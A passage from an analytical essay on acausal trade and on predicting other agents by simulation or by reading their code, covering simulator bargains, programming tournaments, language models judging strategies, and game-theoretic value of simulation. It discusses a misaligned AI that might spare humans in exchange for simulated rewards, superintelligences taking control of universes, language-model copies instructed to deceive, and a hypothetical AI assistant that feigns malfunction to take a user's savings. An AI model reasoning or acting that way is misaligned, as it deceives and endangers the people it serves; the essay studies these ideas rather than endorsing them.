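So the simulators give up as much as they would in an open trade, at least with an AI that values each extra planet equally. Matolcsi accepts this and regards the proposal as a form of acausal trade. An AI that mainly wants to survive would settle for much less. An AI that wants to expand quickly might want more, because delay puts galaxies permanently out of reach. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's estimate that a year's delay loses about three galaxies, which is only one part in five billion of the reachable universe.

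Nate Soares thought success might be too rare for the trade to work. If 75 fair coin tosses separate the failed branches from a successful one, *w* is 2^−75, and each successful branch would have to give up about 4 × 10^22 planets for every Earth it wanted to save. Matolcsi replied that the AI should consider all human civilisations roughly like ours, including those that diverged centuries ago, not only those that split off today. This makes *w* much larger, but the added simulators share less history with the AI and are harder for it to predict.

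Simulators might also disagree about what to reward. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 20% chance that it is in a simulation run by someone who would give it ten planets for sparing the humans, a 15% chance that its simulators would give it ten for not sparing them, and a 65% chance that it is real, in which case sparing them means giving up one planet. Sparing the humans then gains it 2 planets on average and loses it 2.15, so it isn't worthwhile. Matolcsi thinks successful humans are a much more likely explanation for a simulated Earth than any other, but concedes that he may be underestimating the other reasons for simulating it.

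Once the simulator has watched the simulated AI concede, handing over the planets has no further effect on what any real AI does. A CDT simulator would therefore keep them unless it had bound itself earlier or suspected that it was in a simulation too. Matolcsi's simulators hand them over because they care about people in worlds they can't reach, and accept that their policy bears on what happens there. The AI needs no such motive and can be a pure CDT agent.

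### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai replied to Davidson that nobody can yet be very sure acausal trade exists, because decision theory has no accepted formal solution from which to derive it. Even if it had one, whoever is simulating us might follow a different theory, want nothing that we have, or find that the trade requires giving up too much. Davidson answered that people know murder is wrong without having solved ethics, and that it is enough if some powerful agents trade. He thought that CDT allows trade based on simulation, and that EDT and updateless decision theory both seem to favour acausal trade. Updateless decision theory chooses the policy that would have looked best before the agent learned anything. Dai distrusted such surveys of the options, because decision theorists overlooked updatelessness for the field's first half-century.

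The comparison with murder doesn't help Davidson much, since people agree about murder far more than they agree about Newcomb's problem. His point that only some agents are needed is better, but it makes only some trade likely, and that may be too little to justify running the simulations.

Dai also argued that there are too many civilisations to simulate, so a trader could only simulate a sample and use the statistics to decide how to trade. A civilisation could then benefit from trade with others that had never specifically simulated it, without contributing its share. If enough civilisations did this, trade might break down.

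Davidson replied that more civilisations also means more simulators. If each civilisation simulates *k* others at random, each is simulated *k* times on average, however many civilisations there are. The probability that no one simulates a particular civilisation is about e^(−*k*), which is 37% for *k* = 1 and 5% for *k* = 3. For Davidson's figure of *k* = 1 million, it is less than 10^(−434,000).

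This arithmetic assumes that every simulation depicts a civilisation that exists. Most possible histories may never occur anywhere, and a simulator can't check which ones do. If only one simulation in ten million is close enough to a real civilisation to guide a trade with it, a million simulations per civilisation give each an average of 0.1 useful ones, and about 90% of civilisations get none. Simulators may also neglect civilisations that are hard to simulate.

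To deal with free-riders, Davidson suggests that each civilisation reward the ones it simulates only if it sees them rewarding the ones they simulate. Suppose a civilisation loses 0.5 by running a simulation and 1 by giving a reward, and gains 3 by receiving one. A reciprocator then gains a net 1.5 per simulation. A free-rider that simulators recognise with probability *d* gets 3(1 − *d*) on average, so reciprocating is better when *d* is above one half.

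A civilisation could also save the 0.5 by giving to everyone without simulating anyone. If simulators reward all givers, this does better than reciprocating, so simulation dies out and nobody is left to detect free-riders. Reciprocators therefore have to withhold rewards from indiscriminate givers as well, as PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. To identify indiscriminate givers, A has to see how B treats civilisations that give nothing.

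Watching a simulated B choose whom to reward could take a huge amount of computation, because A has to let B run a million simulations of its own. A's million subjects would run a trillion between them, and if the choices of those trillion depend on how their own subjects behave, the next layer has 10^18. A could instead show B invented records of a few generous and selfish civilisations and see how it responds. The records needn't be true, because A is testing B's rule, but B mustn't notice that they're fake. Or A could read the code of B's successor and try to prove that it follows the rule. Davidson left open whether civilisations could reach his equilibrium. A universe without trade is stable too, because a civilisation that starts simulating when nobody else rewards anyone wastes its resources.

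His rule also works only for gifts that the giver can withhold. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, discusses things that many people value just for existing, such as flourishing civilisations. If A creates one, everyone who values it benefits, including free-riders. By contrast, A can stop making music for B's unusual taste without affecting anyone else. For widely shared goods, Forethought relies on ECL, under which free-riding is evidence that similar agents are free-riding too.

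### Alexander's superintelligences and Heinen's critique

Alexander's essay, published on April Fools' Day as a speculation about God, describes an extreme form of mutual simulation. In his story, a superintelligence takes control of each universe. It works out which other universes are simplest, because on his assumptions simpler universes exist to a greater degree, and models everything in them. Two superintelligences can then negotiate because each has a perfect model of both minds. Each runs the same negotiation itself and knows that the other will reach the same result.

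Separate deals would be inefficient, so the superintelligences merge their goals, as in Wei Dai's reply to Critch. Alexander calls this a "values handshake". If two superintelligences expected to have 60% and 40% chances of winning a war against each other, they might adopt a 60–40 mix of their goals. Eventually all of them merge into one entity that maximises everyone's values. Alexander identifies this entity with the moral law. In a closing note, he suggests, much as Davidson later argues, that some superintelligences simulate people to find out which values make for good bargaining partners. If he is kind to a beggar, distant minds that are somehow like the beggar may become friendlier to values like his.

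Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, argues that this trade is impossible whether or not the simulations are perfect. A perfect simulation would be qualitatively identical to a real universe, so Heinen counts it as one. Alexander assumes that real universes can't communicate, so Heinen concludes that the superintelligence can't observe its own simulation and therefore can't trade. This confuses the original with the copy. Alexander rules out contact with the distant universe, but the simulation runs on the superintelligence's own computers, so the superintelligence can observe it without contacting the universe it copies.

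Heinen's objection to imperfect simulations is better. A small error makes the simulation diverge further and further from the original, and nobody can detect this from inside another universe. For example, an error of one part in 10^30 that doubles every day becomes as large as the quantity itself in about 100 days. This is a serious problem for Alexander's superintelligences, which have to predict one another perfectly. It matters less to a trader who wants to know how often a certain kind of civilisation reciprocates. Similarly, a climatologist can describe a typical July without forecasting the weather on a particular day.

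Heinen adds that a simpler mind can simulate a more complex one only with a lag. The superintelligences would need to agree on a limit to their complexity, and they could do so only through the trade that the limit is meant to enable. But universes without contact have no common clock, and A only needs its answer before it spends its resources. If A lacks the memory for the simulation, waiting won't help, but A may still be able to prove something about the stronger mind's code.

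### The moral cost

In Alexander's short story *The Demiurge’s Older Brother* (2017), a new superintelligence assumes that an older and stronger one must exist, and simulates it to negotiate a surrender. It puts the probability that its model has feelings below 2%. The model replies that it is scared, because when it first woke it also assumed that an older rival existed. They agree to protect each other's values and to spare any civilisation that might create another superintelligence, and then the model shuts itself down. If the model did have feelings, the superintelligence created a frightened mind for the negotiation, and that mind ended when the model shut down.

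Yudkowsky argued in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) that the model which best predicts a person may be detailed enough to be a person. If so, an AI that tested and discarded trillions of such models would be killing trillions of people. He proposed a screening test, a "nonperson predicate", which returns 1 for every person and either 0 or 1 for anything else, so a result of 0 means the program is safe to run. A test that always returns 1 meets this definition but never clears a program to run, and Yudkowsky admitted he had no useful test. A commenter on the wiki Arbital noted that a complex enough test might itself create people while examining a program.

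According to Arbital, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "mindcrime" for moral harm that happens inside a machine's thinking. In one of Arbital's examples, an agent models alien civilisations because they might be simulating it, and does so in enough detail to make the aliens conscious. The agent might avoid this by reasoning about probabilities instead of particular individuals. But nobody knows how much detail consciousness requires, so aliens in a less detailed model could still be conscious. According to *mindcrime introduction*, the harm is unusual because it needn't show in the machine's outward behaviour.

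With the numbers in Davidson's reply, this is a large part of the downside. A million simulated Earths with eight billion people each would contain 8 × 10^15 people at any one time. If every civilisation ran that many, simulated people would outnumber real ones by about a million to one, and their lives could easily matter more than anything the trade achieved. Stopping the simulations at the handover wouldn't help, because the simulated people live before it. Buying records of past simulations adds no lives unless the sales encourage the sellers to run more.

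Matolcsi would make the simulated humans unconscious or have willing actors play them. Failing that, he would give them an afterlife good enough that they end up glad to have existed. But he can't make every simulated AI unconscious, because then an AI that knew it was conscious would know it was real, and the promised reward would give it no reason to spare anyone. A trader that only wants information can try to use models too crude to be conscious, but one that wants to influence conscious agents has to be willing to simulate them.

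## What can be learned about an agent without running it

Critch wants to replace simulations with arguments, which works only if we can work out by argument what a simulation would show. For some programs, we can't. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. The halting problem limits simulation too, so it doesn't show that running an agent is the only reliable way to predict it.

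### What no program can decide about all programs

Suppose a program H could always determine whether a program stops. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H would be wrong about D in both cases, so H can't exist. Simulation doesn't solve this problem, because running a program can show that it stops but, however long it runs, can't prove that it never will.

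Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to behaviour in general. It covers any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and that some programs have and others lack. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. "Cooperates with DefectBot" is an example. A program that could decide this could also solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program M stops, you would write a second program that runs M, ignores the result and then cooperates. The second program cooperates with DefectBot exactly when M stops.

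Both theorems assume there is no time limit. If B must act within a trillion steps, A can run B for a trillion steps and see what it does, but there is no general shortcut for finding out sooner. Suppose a predictor P is right about every agent with a limit of a trillion steps and never needs more than half a trillion steps. Someone could write an agent that runs P on itself and does the opposite of what P predicts. This agent finishes well within its limit, and P is wrong about it. A predictor that is right about all such agents must therefore sometimes take almost as long as the agents do.

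The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a computation irreducible if nobody can get its result much faster than by carrying out every step, and he has argued that even very simple systems are often irreducible. The details of a civilisation's history may well be irreducible, but its decision about the forests needn't be, just as a program can count to a trillion without the count affecting what it does.

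None of these results implies that any particular agent is hard to predict. A checker can be right about most programs and return "don't know" for the rest. DupocBot does roughly this when it treats opponents as defectors unless it can prove they will cooperate. Some kinds of agent have no hard cases. Tit for tat only has to remember one move, and if two agents each have a fixed, finite memory, a program can work out everything about how they would play against each other.

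Knowing how many programs are hard to predict doesn't help much in judging how predictable a civilisation is. Hamkins and Miasnikov proved in 2006 that, in one standard model of computation, a simple test solves the halting problem for almost all programs. The test works because a random program usually does something trivial, such as running off the end of its memory tape. Civilisations are unlike both random programs and programs written to defeat a predictor.

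The programs in the impossibility proofs do contain the predictor that is trying to predict them, and B similarly contains a model of A if B is predicting A in return. But the programs also do the opposite of whatever the predictor expects, and a civilisation that wants to trade has no reason to do that.

### Players that predict each other

Game theorists ran into this problem when they asked whether a computer could be a perfectly rational player. The post *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both* argues that if players were offered a reward for correctly answering whether a given program stops, one that always chose the better option would have to solve the halting problem, which no computer can do. Ken Binmore (1987) and Luca Anderlini (1990) modelled the players as Turing machines, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer, with access to each other's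 descriptions. Self-referential arguments like Turing's show that no such machine can respond optimally to every possible opponent.

Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that two players whose algorithms are common knowledge can still both act rationally if the games belong to a natural class of solvable games and both algorithms are rational. Rational play is possible on many other combinations of games and opponents, but each combination needs its own algorithm, and no single algorithm is rational on all of them. A and B would therefore need algorithms suited to each other, without any chance to coordinate. Canning's players also reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing only its own action. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, they therefore predict each other and both defect.

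In repeated games, even complete knowledge of an opponent may not be enough to find the best reply. John Nachbar and William Zame showed in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996) that some computable strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma have no computable best reply. But because later rounds count for less in these games, a player can come as close as it likes to the best payoff by simulating the opponent for enough rounds and ignoring the rest.

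In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) studied players who have to learn from each other's past moves. Their example is matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins a prize if the coins match, and the other wins one if they don't. If the prize is always a dollar, both players should choose at random with equal probability, and each knows that the other will. In Foster and Young's version, the prize depends on which sides the players choose. The matcher might get an ice cream for two heads and a milkshake for two tails. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

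Suppose they play every day, and the mismatcher seems to be alternating and due to play tails, so the matcher plays tails. But a mismatcher who predicts well will foresee this and play heads, so the matcher's prediction is wrong. For both players to predict well, at least one must intend to choose at random. A rational player does that only when heads and tails are exactly equally good given its prediction. If its preferences could have been anything within a continuous range, the probability of an exact tie is zero.

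Foster and Young prove a version of this for players who plan ahead, whatever their initial beliefs and however they learn. They say a player learns to predict if the average squared error of its forecasts shrinks to zero. In the games they describe, with probability one, some player never meets this standard. According to the published abstract, forecasts are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time". An outside observer may still find regularities, since the players' long-run averages can approach an equilibrium while their day-to-day predictions keep failing.

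The result depends on a conflict between the players, in which the mismatcher gains by being unpredictable. The forests-and-music game has no such conflict, because a civilisation that wants a reward for cooperating conditionally gains if others predict it correctly. A and B also never see each other's moves, so they can't learn from them.

A related problem does affect them. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that rational players learn to predict each other if each one's initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is using. Nachbar objected that this condition is hard to meet. Foster and Young give an example in which two short-sighted players of matching pennies each believe that the other plays heads with some fixed, unknown probability. Each responds by playing heads for certain on some days and tails for certain on others, a strategy that neither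 had considered possible. A could make the same mistake if its list of possible civilisations left out the ones reasoning about A.

### Predictions that need no run

A beginner at chess can be confident of losing to a champion without being able to predict any of the champion's moves. A beginner who could predict them all could play at the champion's level by making the same moves. Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty", after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, for being uncertain about an agent's actions but confident about the outcome.

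Under the standard chess rating formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91%, counting a draw as half a win. That prediction takes one subtraction and a short formula, while simulating the two players' brains would take an enormous amount of computation. But ratings summarise past games, so the information still comes from running the players, even if the person using the rating didn't watch. An agent without a record is harder to predict, and a predictor would need reasons based on how the agent works. For example, an engineer might expect a new chess program to win because its code searches millions of positions for the ones that lead to checkmate.

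A can learn some of what it needs to know about B without running B. If B decides to plant forests, A can expect there to be forests without knowing how B will breed the trees or prepare the soil. A can also expect a capable B to notice any opportunities for profitable trade. And if B predicts well, A can expect it to avoid being exploited, so B won't cooperate with an A that was going to defect. This is half of the conditional rule A hopes B follows.

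The other half, that B will cooperate if A does, doesn't follow from B's competence. B does best if it takes A's music and keeps its own planets, so predicting that B will do well by its own standards is, if anything, a reason to expect B to exploit A when it can. A has to show that B can't exploit it, perhaps because B expects A to detect the plan. But then A needs to know what B believes about A, which it can't infer from B's general competence.

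A might instead reason that a competent civilisation will have become a conditional cooperator, because conditional cooperators do best in the long run. Whether they do depends on whom they meet, and the programming contests show how much difference this makes.

### The visible-source contest of 2013

In 2013, the LessWrong user AlexMennen ran a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament between programs. Each program played every other program once, and had ten seconds to read its opponent's source code and cooperate or defect. If a program ran out of time, it scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent scored as if the program had defected. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries, and a reader later reran the contest 100 times. The table shows six of the entries.

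| Entrant | What the program did | Original score | Mean of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Defected at random half the time | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Defected at random half the time | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Simulated its opponent, with an extra check | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | Cooperated with CooperateBot, stalled and defected against the rest | 33 | 37.08 |
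| CooperateBot | Always cooperated | 24 | 26.12 |

The top three programs in the original contest all ignored their opponents' code. But luck played a large part in the original scores, since three programs that simply cooperated got 24, 26 and 28. When reruns averaged out the luck, the best random program came third, behind one that stalled and one that simulated. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, takes the original result as a sign of how thoroughly attempts to analyse code had failed, but the reruns don't support such a strong reading.

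The contest provides little evidence about whether reading or running opponents' programs is the better way to find conditional cooperators, because there were few to find. selbram's program was meant to copy any opponent that properly simulated it, and selbram had expected many such opponents and a lot of mutual cooperation. In the original contest, the program defected against everyone. A participant checked the programs that had cooperated with it and found that all but two would also have cooperated with DefectBot. In this field, an entrant could do well by defecting without learning anything about its opponents.

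Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting. A program that ran it twice needed 18 seconds, ran out of time and got nothing instead of the 1 point for mutual defection. Quinn expected 1 point from such opponents anyway, so the delay only lowered their scores, which helps in a contest with one winner. Several entrants had protected themselves with timers that abandoned a slow simulation. Quinn had heard that players might delete the waiting commands from an opponent's code before running it, and added a decoy to fool them, but nobody had deleted such commands. A program that did so would have combined the two methods, reading the opponent's code to find the commands and then running the rest.

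Some entries read their opponents' code only superficially. SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot based its decision partly on whether the opponent's code contained words such as "quine", the term for a program that prints its own text. It cooperated with DefectBot because DefectBot's code contained none of the words it searched for, and it came last in the original contest and in the reruns.

### The simulation contest of 2014

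The next year's contest had a different organiser and different rules, set out in *Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament*. Programs could no longer see each other's code, but the organiser gave them a built-in tool for running an opponent from any starting history and observing its move. Each match had 100 rounds, and each program had five seconds per round. The lower-scoring half of the field dropped out after every round robin, until one program won or there was a tie. The organiser ran the tournament 1,000 times.

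Two of the 11 entries, CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot, shared first place. In 963 of the 1,000 runs, the same three programs reached the final and cooperated with each other throughout. All three used simulations, without reading any code, to find out whether their opponent would punish a defection, which is close to what A wants to know about B. They generally cooperated if the opponent would punish a defection and defected if it wouldn't.

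But simulation may not have added much. According to its author, a program called SimHatingTitForTat, which never simulated other programs, had the second-highest average score. DavidMonRoBot's author thought plain tit for tat would have done about as well. Over 100 rounds, a program learns a great deal about its opponent from past moves alone, but A and B play only one round.

Nested simulations caused problems even with the supplied tool. While the contest was open, one participant's test program beat a sample program 500 points to 0. Another participant traced this result to the time limits, which interfered with each other when one simulation ran inside another.

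Small fields like these can't show which strategies are good in general. Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, around 1980, made tit for tat famous. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) describes a much larger tournament of every strategy in a library of more than 250. Tit for tat didn't win, and the best performer from Axelrod's second tournament came 16th. The entrants of 2013 and 2014 were also hobbyists with limited time, some of them new to the programming language. The 2013 and 2014 contests do show that competence alone doesn't lead to conditional cooperation, because a competent civilisation that expected a field like the one in 2013 would defect.

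### Language models as readers of code

The entrants in 2013 had to write a program that could understand other programs, which is very hard to do by hand. Language models can now do part of this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave several models the code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the programs to find the right answers.

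The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced nearly all the names in the code with meaningless strings, it was still right 84.2% of the time, so it wasn't relying on names like "TitForTat". Models did significantly worse on programs that make random choices. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

Predictions about this accurate would be good enough for the forests-and-music game. Suppose two conditional cooperators each read the other correctly 88% of the time, independently, and defect when they misread. They cooperate with each other 77% of the time, and each gets 2.87 on average, almost as much as the 3 they would get if both always cooperated. If they mistake a defector for a cooperator 12% of the time, the defector gets 1.48 on average.

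The question put to the models was easier, however. Cooperating with an unconditional cooperator is not evidence that an agent follows the conditional rule A is looking for. CooperateBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, while PrudentBot, which comes closest to what A wants, exploits them.

It's also unclear how much of this counts as prediction without running the code. Mistral Small, which answers immediately by default, went from 40.2% to 79.7% when it reasoned step by step first. Ten rounds are few enough to trace by hand, and the standard prompt described the model as an expert in tracing execution. A model that works through the code line by line is simulating it slowly in words. A better test of reading would use programs that take far too long to trace but whose outcome can be worked out with a short argument.

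Real opponents may also write code to mislead an agent that reads it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs for repeated games, with each copy able to see its opponent's previous program. Only the copies told to deceive where it would help used feints, and they didn't score substantially more than their opponents. This is mildly encouraging for agents that read their opponents' code, though the deceivers and their targets were equally capable because they were the same model.

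### Language models as judges of written strategies

Glass had language models interpret strategies written in plain English instead of code. In his game, one player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally with a recipient or keeps them all. The dictator's strategy can depend on the text of the recipient's strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 read both texts and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Each of the nine strategies played dictator against all nine, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions.

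When two other models repeated the exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original decision in 79 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78. All the disagreements were about borderline classifications, such as whether a strategy that responds to its recipient counts as having a norm of reciprocity. With Glass's payoffs, a strategy loses about five times as much when a dictator wrongly refuses to share with it as when it shares needlessly itself.

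The highest-scoring strategy, Mirror, shares if and only if the recipient would share with it. When Mirror meets Mirror, the text is consistent with both players sharing and with both taking, and working through "it shares if I share if it shares" never settles which. All three models picked the reading in which both share. FairBot reaches cooperation through Löb's theorem, and grounded FairBot through its occasional blind cooperation, but the models had no such mechanism. Glass describes their choice as a disposition of the arena rather than of either strategy.

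A and B have no common arena, so each would have to interpret the other's rule for itself. If A settled on sharing while B settled on taking, A would make the music and get nothing. The three models' agreement is some evidence that capable readers favour the cooperative answer, but those models learned from much the same human writing, and two come from the same company.

Two of the strategies avoid this circularity. One shares if copies of the recipient's strategy would share with each other. The other, called Chivalry, treats a recipient as that recipient would treat someone who always shares. Neither test refers to the dictator, so the dictator can apply it without predicting a prediction about itself. A could apply the same tests to B, and both would be easier than predicting whether B would cooperate with A. But they are less informative, because neither directly shows how B treats A.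 Both strategies also scored lower than Mirror.

In Glass's game, the text is the strategy because the model carries out whatever it contains, so a strategy can't read as generous and then take everything. The texts were also short, and the rules banned secret handshakes. By contrast, even if A had a copy of B's constitution, A would still have to work out whether B obeys it.

### Readable agents and opaque agents

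Reading an agent's code works best when only a small part of it determines the agent's decision, as in tit for tat, where the line that matters is easy to find. One reading can also cover many situations, whereas a run covers only one. The code of Margaret Sy's program gives the exact probability of defection, 80%, while an estimate from 100 runs would typically be off by a few percentage points. Reading is also safer than running the agent when it stalls or simulates its observer in return.

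An agent can make itself easier to predict by handing the decision to a small procedure. Suppose B's government commits to following a short published rule on whether to plant forests for strangers. A could then analyse the rule in full and would need to study the rest of B's civilisation only to judge whether B would still follow the rule if doing so became burdensome.

Running a large neural network is a better way to predict its behaviour than inspecting it, as Cooper and colleagues argued. Someone can have all the billions of numbers that define a network and still not know what it will do. The program that executes those numbers is short, but reading it doesn't help, because it would be the same for a generous network and a selfish one. Interpretability researchers can link some of the numbers to recognisable concepts, but they are far from being able to derive how the network will act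 in a new situation. Running the network can still mislead, because it might cooperate in every situation except one that the tester never thought to try. Even partly interpreting the network can help by suggesting which situations to test.

An evolved civilisation is probably at least as opaque as a neural network, and A has no copy of B to run. To simulate B, A must first reconstruct it from general knowledge, so the reconstruction can only be as good as A's abstract model of civilisations like B. Running the reconstruction may still be worthwhile, because A may have no other way to work out the consequences of its own model.

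## How much one more simulation is worth

Whether A should run any simulations depends on whether the first one is worth the resources it uses, given what A has already learned by reasoning. A traveller with a reliable timetable, for example, has no reason to go and watch the trains even once. Diminishing returns mean only that later simulations add less than earlier ones. The reader who questioned Critch's efficiency claim in *acausal normalcy* inferred from diminishing returns that an agent should mix its methods of prediction and run at least some simulations, but that conclusion also requires the first simulation to be worth running.

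### Paying to see the other player's move

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses simulation games, which are ordinary two-player games in which player 1 can also pay a cost *c* to simulate player 2 once. The simulation shows the exact move player 2 is about to make, including the result of any random choice, and player 1 then makes the best reply. Player 2 can't simulate player 1 or react to being simulated.

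Player 1 should pay no more than the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. Let π(*b*) be the probability that player 2 makes move *b*, and let u(*a*, *b*) be player 1's payoff from playing *a* against it. The value of simulating is then

Σ π(*b*) × max u(*a*, *b*) − max Σ π(*b*) × u(*a*, *b*),

where the sums cover player 2's moves and each maximum is over player 1's. The first term is the average payoff of a player who sees each move and makes the best reply to it. The second is the payoff of a player who knows only the probabilities and has to choose on that basis. The difference is never negative. It is zero if one reply is best against everything player 2 might do.

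In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble invest it. If Bobble has instructed the AI to cooperate, the investment makes $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. Otherwise the AI pretends to malfunction and takes all $150,000. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
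|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusts Bobble, Bobble gains by defecting, so Alice walks out and they both get nothing. Bobble then shares some of the AI's code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run it in a sandbox and see what it will do.

Suppose Bobble defects with probability *p*. If Alice trusts it without simulating it, she expects 25(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 25 − 125*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 0.2. If she simulates it, she trusts it only when it is going to cooperate, and expects 25(1 − *p*) before paying the programmer. Up to *p* = 0.2, she would have trusted Bobble anyway, so the simulation is worth 100*p*, the expected loss it saves her. Above 0.2, she would have walked out, so it is worth 25(1 − *p*), the expected profit she would have missed.

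A simulation is therefore worth 1 when *p* is 1%, 20 when *p* is 20%, and 12.5 when *p* is 50%. It is worth most, 20, when Alice is undecided about whether to trust Bobble, so she never buys one that costs more than that.

For the forests-and-music game, the formula gives seeing B's move a value of zero, because defecting is A's best reply to either move. But A does gain from learning B's rule. Let *q* be the probability that B is a conditional cooperator, and suppose it otherwise defects. A expects 3*q* from cooperating and 1 from keeping its resources. If A could learn B's rule first, it would expect 3*q* + (1 − *q*). Knowing the rule is therefore worth 2*q* when *q* is below a third and 1 − *q* when it is above. This is at most 2/3, so A should never spend more than two thirds of the value it places on its resources to learn the rule.

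### Why a lower price doesn't mean more simulation

When running a simulation subtracts 7 from Alice's payoff, the trust game has an equilibrium in which Bobble defects 7% of the time. Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly. She averages 16.25 whether or not she simulates, because at this defection rate the average benefit of simulating exactly offsets this subtraction. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating. It also averages 25 by defecting, because a defection earns 150 but succeeds only when Alice doesn't simulate, which happens one time in six.

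In 600 such deals, Alice would simulate 500 times. Bobble would defect 42 times, and she would catch 35 of these and lose her savings in the other 7. Both players still do better than if she always walked out. The option to simulate makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it, because there are also equilibria in which Bobble defects at least 72% of the time. A simulation is then worth no more than 7, so Alice walks out without running one.

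If the price of a simulation fell from $7,000 to $1,000, Alice would still simulate 5/6 of the time, but Bobble would defect 1% of the time instead of 7%. Alice's rate has to leave Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and her costs don't affect Bobble's payoffs. If she simulated less often, Bobble would always defect, and if she simulated more often, Bobble would never defect and she would be paying for nothing.

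An undetected defection gains Bobble 125 (150 instead of 25), and a detected one loses it 25. Alice's simulation rate is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, or 125/150. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in other games too, the simulator's behaviour stays constant as the simulation cost changes, while the other player's probabilities change linearly, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium can jump. In the trust game, it jumps at a cost of 20, above which Alice never simulates.

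Alice's payoff is 25 − 1.25*c*, while Bobble gets 25 at any cost between 0 and 20. Bobble therefore has a reason to share enough code to bring the cost of simulation below 20, but no reason to lower it further.

So how often agents simulate is a poor guide to how much simulation matters to them. Alice would do just as well in any single deal by trusting Bobble without simulating it. She benefits from simulation because Bobble mostly cooperates when it expects her to simulate most of the time.

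All this assumes that the simulation is never wrong. Suppose the programmer gets the answer wrong one time in ten. A simulation is then worth at most 16, and worth nothing when *p* is below 2.7%, because Alice would trust Bobble even after a warning. If simulating takes 7 off Alice's payoff, Bobble would defect about 10% of the time and Alice would have to simulate 94% of the time. She would use this simulation more often than the perfect one and get only about 12 on average.

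Kovařík and colleagues show that in a large class of trust games, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. The class covers games in which both players would gain if player 2 could commit to a move in advance, except for some games with tied payoffs. In other games, simulation can make one or both players worse off. Working out whether simulation would help can take a lot of computation, since no known method is fast for every large game. But when the payoff loss from simulating is small and no two payoffs in the game are equal, a program can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

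### Learning the probabilities but not the move

Alice's programmer could predict the AI's move even if the AI chose at random. But an agent may use random numbers that nobody else can reproduce, for example from a quantum device. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) therefore study a simulator who learns the other player's probabilities but not the actual move. If a robot plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, simulating it this way doesn't help anyone beat it.

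In their version of the trust game, Bob submits a robot to act for him. If Alice trusts the robot and it cooperates, she and Bob get 20 each. If it defects, she loses 100 and he gains 100. If Alice walks out, both get nothing. Simulating the robot costs her 2.

Suppose Bob plans to submit a robot that always cooperates. He could do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would still trust it after simulating it. He can keep lowering the rate to 83.3%, where she expects to gain nothing by trusting the robot. At 85% she would just earn back the 2 she paid to simulate it, but Bob can go lower because she has already spent that money when she decides whether to trust the robot. Alice can foresee this, so she doesn't simulate. Bob then does best with a robot that always defects, and Alice walks out.

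Kovařík and colleagues extend this negative result to all games in which player 2 sees player 1's choice before moving and never picks a reply when another would be better for both. In these games, learning only the probabilities never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than the ones they already had.

Simulation helps again if Alice can trust the robot partially and the robot can't tell. Partial trust gives both players 10 if the robot cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25. Bob won't go below 88.2% cooperation, because at lower rates Alice would switch from full to partial trust and he would lose more than he gained. At 88.2%, full trust is worth 5.9 to Alice, which is more than the cost of the simulation.

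In the resulting equilibrium with these payoffs, Bob submits the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and one that always defects the other 8%. Alice simulates 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially. She gets about 3.4 on average and he gets about 17.2.

Simulation can also help players who must first agree on one of several ways to cooperate. In some games, both players do better if one learns only the probabilities of the other's moves and not the actual move, because the other can then keep secret a random choice, such as a password.

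A's position is closer to the 2024 version. From many runs of a reconstructed B, A could at best learn how often such civilisations cooperate, not what the real B will do. B could exploit this as Bob does. If A cooperates whenever it expects to get slightly more than 1, B needs to cooperate only a little over a third of the time. B would then average about 4.3 and A about 1, so A would have gained nothing to make up for the resources used by the simulations.

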